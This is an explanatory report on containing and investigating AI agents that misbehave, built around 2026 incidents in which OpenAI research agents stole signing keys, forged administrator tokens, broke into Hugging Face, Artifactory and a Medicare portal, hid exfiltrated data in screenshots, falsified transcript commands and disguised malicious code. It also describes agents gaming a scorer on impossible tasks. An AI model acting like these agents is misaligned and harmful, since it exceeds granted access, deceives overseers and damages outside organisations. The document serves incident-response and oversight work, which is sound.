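### Why a stolen signing key has to be replaced

Revoking the tokens a team knows about is not enough when an agent has stolen the key that signs them, because the agent can sign new ones. An access token contains text stating who its holder is, what the holder may do and when the permission expires. The issuing service uses a private key to compute a signature from this text. When someone presents the token, the service checks the signature and the expiry date, often without checking whether it ever issued the token.

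Suppose a team finds three forged administrator tokens and revokes them by adding their serial numbers to a list of tokens the service refuses. Anyone with the signing key can still create a fourth token with a new serial number and a valid signature. The service will accept it because its number isn't on the list.

The team therefore has to replace the key. It should first block the route the agent used to reach the old key, or the agent could steal the new one the same way. It then creates the new key on a clean machine and makes every service reject anything signed with the old key. In a routine replacement, services may accept both keys for a few days so that nobody loses access, but after a theft, that overlap would also let the thief keep using the stolen key.

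If the team rejects the old key immediately, legitimate tokens stop working too, so the team has to issue new ones to the people and programs that need them. It also has to look for accounts the thief created while the old key worked, because an account with its own password may still work after the change. Any later attempt to use the old key is a strong warning sign, much like the use of a decoy credential.

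OpenAI's agents stole Artifactory's signing key on July 13. Half an hour later, they were using a forged administrator token to list the service's users, groups and permissions. They also copied the key to an outside site. Revoking the forged token would not have stopped the agents that found the key on July 19 and used it to forge another token.

Hugging Face had a similar problem. On July 12, OpenAI's agents forged a token using signing material taken from Hugging Face's production systems, then used the token to download the 731-megabyte CyberGym file.

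OpenAI does not mention replacing the Artifactory key in its account of the clean-up. Staff may have replaced it while rebuilding the affected systems. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from that research environment, which would have made the key useless there unless another service still accepted it.

### OpenAI's clean-up from July 20

OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of July 19, but stopping the runs did not end the agents' access. An agent had created an administrator account at 16:48 that day, and responders deleted it only at 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

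Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six sets of programs that agents had started in the company's systems. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories (separate sections of the package store) that agents had used for messages. Closing only the main message board would probably have left agents with other places to write.

On the same day, OpenAI blocked anyone from launching ExploitGym. The company initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in that research environment and required each to run in its own small virtual machine. It also prevented anyone from creating the kind of internet-facing load balancer that agents had set up the day before. Staff reinstalled the servers they knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

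OpenAI then extended the shutdown from one test to a family of models. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using models in the same family as the research model behind most of the attack, and had locked down the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain why it needed to do this two days after the reported shutdown.

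On July 29, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and a developer may keep many. This one had little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook, and it may have been available for six days after the shutdown seemed complete. To avoid missing one, a developer needs an up-to-date list of every checkpoint and derived model and where each one runs.

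Restricting access to the weights gives some protection when that list is incomplete, because staff and agents can't start new copies from files they can't open. OpenAI moved the checkpoints it had identified to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. Deleting the weights would have been stronger containment, but investigators then couldn't have tested the model.

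### Hugging Face's response and OpenAI's first attempt

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so Hugging Face could not pause them or save their memory and had to shut them out instead. It closed the two flaws in its dataset processing that had let them in, removed their footholds from its clusters and rebuilt the compromised servers. It also set stricter rules for which programs its clusters would run.

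Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the intrusion had affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. This was sensible because the agents had read whole stores of secrets, and a list of the ones they had copied might well be incomplete. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens, although it had not yet established whether the agents had reached any customer data.

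The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential replacement and immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked. With immutable infrastructure, staff replace a server with a new one built from a clean image instead of repairing it. This removes hidden changes on the server, but not copies of credentials that an agent has stored elsewhere. Hugging Face's measures also left the agents free to act, and some went on attacking OpenAI's systems.

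OpenAI's earlier response, from July 5 to 7, included several of the right steps, such as preserving Artifactory's storage and revoking the agents' credentials, but staff concentrated on the compromised service. OpenAI reports no restrictions at that time on the model or on ExploitGym, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. In late July, OpenAI kept ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically allow even lower-risk hacking tests to restart. Once the agents were the likely source of further attacks, containment had to cover their model, their tasks and everywhere they could communicate, as well as Artifactory.

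### What official guidance recommends

NIST's 2025 guide, the third revision of its incident-response advice, distinguishes containment, which prevents an incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes malware, compromised accounts and other ways to regain access. NIST suggests automating some containment, for example by halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others), but also wants responders to be able to contain incidents manually. It does not prescribe a fixed order of steps.

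NIST advises responders to look for signs of persistence on other possible targets as well as on the systems they know an intruder attacked. If they skip this or do it superficially, the incident may continue elsewhere without their knowledge. This applies directly to agents that use shared services. Other parts of the guide are a poorer fit, such as the advice to tell human resources about malicious insiders. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the guide among the areas for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.)

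NIST, NSA and CISA published more specific advice in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, reports that the agencies particularly had in mind unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The models in the OpenAI incident fit that description.

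The agencies recommend building ways to block or terminate agents quickly, and deciding in advance how to respond to particular situations. They also want organisations to map the places where an agent could persist, and to pay special attention to ways of copying a model's weights or running it without monitoring. The late discovery of OpenAI's last checkpoint is a good argument for keeping such a map.

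The agencies list collecting evidence before shutting down an agent's activity, but responders need not finish copying everything before they pause the agent. The agencies also ask for rapid termination, so they probably don't intend such a delay. For recovery, they ask organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's fixes before the July 7 restart did not meet this standard, because agents reached the internet again within hours.

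In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA count an event as an "SI control incident" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection. When an alarm goes off, responders often can't tell whether a prompt injection was the cause until they have examined the logs, so they should contain the agent in the same way in both cases.

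CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert from the end of November 2026, covers outside attackers who use agents, but its advice on preparation is also useful for a company's own agents. It recommends designating people who can carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. Without this, finding a manager at night to approve revoking a password may take longer than revoking it. The alert also advises teams to practise copying disks and memory quickly.

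### The cost of a sudden stop

Companies increasingly connect agents to live systems, where a sudden stop can cause harm. Suppose the billing agent is sending 600 invoices, and the team pauses it after 350. If the agent has not recorded which invoices it sent, a new run might start from the first invoice and bill 350 customers twice. A paused agent may also hold a database lock that makes other programs wait. Revoking a credential that several programs share interrupts all of them.

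Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that existing frameworks such as NIST's guide do not adequately address AI incidents, partly because responders may be unable to see why a system acted. If responders can't establish how far an incident extends, they may suspend much more than necessary. Good logs therefore make containment less disruptive as well as more effective, since a team that knows which 40 runs could read a script doesn't have to stop all 300.

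Letting an agent finish its work may cause more damage than stopping it. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer interviewed for TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by acting on it. For example, an agent repairing a failing service might restart the wrong server, then treat the resulting errors as a reason to restart others. Stopping the agent early would leave fewer servers to repair.

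Developers can reduce the harm by making each action either finish completely or have no effect, as many databases do with groups of changes. In the billing example, the system could also block duplicate invoice numbers, so that the task could be safely restarted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends ways to restore a system to a known good version and to keep part of it working when other functions fail. It also recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

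One option is to restrict the agent to read-only access. The billing agent could still answer customers' questions about their invoices, but could not send or change any. Read-only access is most useful when the warning sign is persistence, because it should prevent the agent from saving a script or creating an account. However, it does not prevent every form of persistence. Some of OpenAI's agents left messages just by requesting web pages with made-up names, because the cache recorded the names.

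Restricting an agent to read-only access does little to stop it from hoarding data, since it needs only read permission to make copies. If a team suspects a billing agent of hoarding payroll records, the team should remove the agent's access to the payroll system and block its outbound connections. The agent might still be able to answer questions about invoices through the company's own customer service software.

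Narrow permissions also make it less disruptive to stop an agent completely. If each run has its own credential for one database, revoking that credential interrupts only that run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also advises replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete, so any credentials that responders overlook soon stop working. But short lifetimes don't help against an agent with a stolen signing key, because it can choose the expiry dates of the tokens it forges.

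## Investigating and deciding on a restart

The team has stopped the billing agent that logged in to the payroll system, and has saved copies of its machine and logs. Before the team restarts any billing agent, it has to find out what this one took and why.

### What an investigation has to answer

Establishing what the agent gathered is most urgent, because other people may need to act on the findings. The credential ledger lists the passwords, and the payroll system's own records show which salaries the agent read with them.

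Next, the team traces where the data went. Firewall logs record connections but may not show what passed through them. OpenAI describes how one of its agents put a small program into a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The program requested data and displayed it on the page, and the agent read the data from the screenshot. A search of the network traffic for stolen text would have found only an image.

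The team also has to find every other run that used what the agent gathered, and some of those runs may look harmless. On July 11, an agent in a separate test read four files of results that other agents had taken from Hugging Face's servers and uploaded to a public dataset. That agent never accessed those servers itself, so a search for runs that attacked them would have missed it.

The team repeats its post-reset checks to find out what remains. Working out why the agent behaved as it did usually takes longest. The team can revoke passwords and warn the owners of the data before it knows the reason, but it needs the reason to judge whether a restart is safe.

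### Telling the causes apart

The same login to the payroll system could have at least six causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The agent's normal route failed just before it misbehaved, and other runs got stuck at the same point | Rerun the task in a form the agent can finish |
| Rewarded shortcuts | The model takes similar shortcuts in unrelated tasks | Compare versions of the model from before and after training |
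| Outside instructions | An email, web page or memory entry that the agent read contains the instruction | Rerun the task without that text |
| Stolen account | The payroll system recorded actions that are missing from the agent's log | Check whether the agent was running at the time, and where the login came from |
| Excess permissions | The launcher granted the access, and ordinary runs use it too | Remove the access and see whether the agent looks for another way in |
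| Faulty alarm | The payroll system has no record of the login | Run the detector again on the original records |

It makes sense to check first for a faulty alarm, which may take only minutes, and then for a stolen account, because stopping the agent won't stop an outsider who is using its password. Investigators can be misled if they rely on account names alone. OpenAI's agents used credentials belonging to ordinary Hugging Face users, so an investigator who went by the names would have blamed people who had only left a token in public.

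An incident may have more than one cause. Suppose the billing database's password expired at midnight and 40 runs got stuck that night. In 37 of them, the agent reported that it could not log in. In the other three, it searched for another password and found the payroll one in a settings file. The expired password explains why the agent got stuck, but not why it searched for another password in three of the runs. If the team only renews the password, the agent may do the same the next time it gets stuck.

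Training can encourage an agent to look for shortcuts. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the stored original, copied it exactly, and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the July incident, although most of it was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites. OpenAI also notes that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

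### The tasks no model had solved

OpenAI's best evidence about the cause of the July incident comes from the tasks themselves. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

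This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board because they were stuck. But being stuck was not enough. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over 20,000 agents, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, and only about 1,200 agents used the board. Some of the others may have run out of time before they found it, since agents with more time were more likely to join. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, because an agent with an easy task finishes early.

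A task that no model has solved may still be possible. Yet ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of tasks are impossible, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over the 198 that no model has solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some impossible tasks by a route the developers did not intend. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted such a route because it never checked which flaw a model had used.

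Given this finding, an easy precaution for operators is to list the tasks that no run has ever completed and have a person look at each one before giving it to more agents.

### Hugging Face's inquiry

Hugging Face had to investigate without access to the agents, and at first without knowing whose they were. According to its technical timeline, which Schneier quotes, it reconstructed what happened in the attack from logs on an outside sandbox the agents had used, then matched them with records from its own platform. It gave more than 17,000 events to AI analysis agents, which worked out their order, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours when it would usually take days.

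Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the logs, which were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

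Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one. This is good advice even for investigators who have a commercial provider's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues were working inside OpenAI and still ran into filters until the company gave them a version without them.

These logs gave Hugging Face a much clearer picture of what the agents did than of why they did it. It had their commands but not their reasoning, which may be why it concluded that they were after the test's solutions. The logs also helped identify the attacker. When OpenAI got in touch on July 20, Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

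### METR and Redwood's inquiry

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and examined about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

The later visits gave the investigators much more complete evidence. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see what was missing, they picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only a minority of the messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of that activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, which let the investigators find the exact action that wrote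 93 out of 100 random messages, and the probable author of six more. They discovered only on this third visit that agents had falsified some of the commands in their transcripts.

Other investigators can use the same method. If a team takes 100 logins from the payroll system and finds only 30 in its agents' logs, it knows that either the logs are badly incomplete or someone else is logging in.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed to exclude how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The inquiry therefore provides no independent check on OpenAI's account of its early alarms or its explanation that training had rewarded shortcuts.

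OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, and allowed only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning to be quoted word for word. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. Readers have to take both statements largely on trust.

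The investigators' reliance on AI is probably a more serious limitation. They could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive.

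Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but doubt they would have caught any. A second analysis by another developer's model would have reduced the risk of missing lies, though not removed it, since different models can make the same mistakes.

### Reasoning as evidence of motive

Investigators of human insiders rarely have anything as revealing as an agent's chain of thought. In the July incident, agents wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought, and seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read them. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write there. This makes the chain of thought more useful as evidence, because a model punished for mentioning a shortcut might learn to take it without mentioning it.

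Even candid reasoning may not establish why an agent acted. An analysis agent examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most had several motives, so these counts do not show which one mattered.

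When the analysis agent chose one main motive for each agent, it classified about 60 per cent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully, and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The agents' actions support interest in the scorer as the motive, since they had already worked out how to produce the flags.

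An agent's written reasoning can also leave out an intention that its actions suggest. Searches of the transcripts found very little reasoning about deceiving people. But the agent that made the malicious code change labelled it as temporary diagnostics, apparently to make it look harmless to anyone at Hugging Face who saw it. An investigator who looked only for written plans to deceive could have missed this.

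A team should test the agent's stated reason. Suppose a billing agent wrote that it used the payroll password because its own had expired. The team can check the database's records for a failed login, then rerun the task ten times in an isolated copy where the agent's own password works. If the agent still uses the payroll password in four of the ten reruns, the expired password was not the whole cause.

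Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it as part of the containment and said its own researchers could not use it either. A developer could avoid this conflict between containment and investigation by keeping one copy in an isolated environment for investigators.

### Whom to tell, and when

As soon as the organisation knows whose data or credentials the agent reached, it should warn those people, without waiting to find the cause. The Australian Medicare breach shows how long warning people can take when nobody has a deadline.

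In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

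| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident internally, after a review of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
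| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

The breach went undetected for the first eight weeks. OpenAI knew about it for the next four but had not yet reported it. The government was responsible for part of the remaining delay, because the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records or credentials, or kept access to the server. But the agent had created a small test file there, and Services Australia could not check for anything left behind until it knew about the breach. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public, he said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Australian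 prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports his anger at the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a 72-hour limit for reporting the Medicare breach had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 15, almost four weeks before it sent the email.

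Neither law would necessarily have covered the breach, though. Most of the categories of critical safety incident in SB 53, as signed in 2025, require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Hoarding credentials or leaving an account behind would often fit none of these categories. SB 53 also directs reports to the state, so a developer could meet its deadline without telling the organisation its agent had broken into.

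Both laws apply to companies that develop advanced models. A company that only uses a billing agent would probably have no duty under either, but ordinary data-breach laws could require it to notify employees whose salary records the agent had copied.

Australia may go further. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published a government-commissioned review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. One of its 18 recommendations is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

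The government accepted all the recommendations on November 10. It has promised only to consider compulsory reporting, which is not yet law, although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents it as settled. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and may introduce legislation in 2027.

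The deadline for reporting misaligned behaviour should run from the day a company discovers the incident. The company should report to the affected organisation as well as the government, and send the report to someone who will read it that day. Because OpenAI emailed a public inbox, Services Australia lost a day and a half that a phone call might have saved.

### Conditions for a restart

A team should meet four conditions before its agents resume work. The first is to have an explanation of the cause that has passed a test. In the billing example, the explanation has to show why the agent used the payroll password in three runs but not in the other 37. If two causes remain plausible, the team can fix both.

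Second, the team has to clear what the agent left behind, including anything on outside websites. It should also ask other organisations to confirm that they have cancelled any credentials the agent took from them. When OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, it had cleared the old message board but had not dealt with the reasons agents built it.

Third, the team has to show that its detector would catch the same behaviour again. OpenAI tested auto-review, a system in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the July attack. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Testing on old records is a good start, but it cannot show what an agent would do after the system blocked it.

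The team should therefore also start new runs in an isolated copy where the agent can access an expired password and a decoy credential. If agents misuse the decoy in 20 runs and the detector catches all 20, it could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such cases. If it catches 60 out of 60, that figure falls to about 5 per cent. The team also needs harmless runs to measure the false-alarm rate.

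The agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person to the hacking or cheating, and found between three and six. None alerted anyone, in some cases because they saw no way to. An operator can provide a tool for reporting that a task is impossible or that something looks wrong. Developers should also make sure that an honest report does not score lower in training than a successful cheat.

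Finally, a named person has to approve the restart. OpenAI plans to specify who may do this after a misalignment incident, and now approves each type of work separately, with network limits and monitoring specific to that work. The approver, like the person who decides on a pause, should come from outside the project. They should write down the evidence for each condition, which runs may resume, and what would make them stop the agents again.

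Sometimes an investigation doesn't find the cause. The person in charge might then allow ten billing runs with read-only access to invoices and no way to reach payroll, and have someone review every log before allowing more. That risk is reasonable if repeating the behavior could do little harm, but not if the agents can create administrator accounts.
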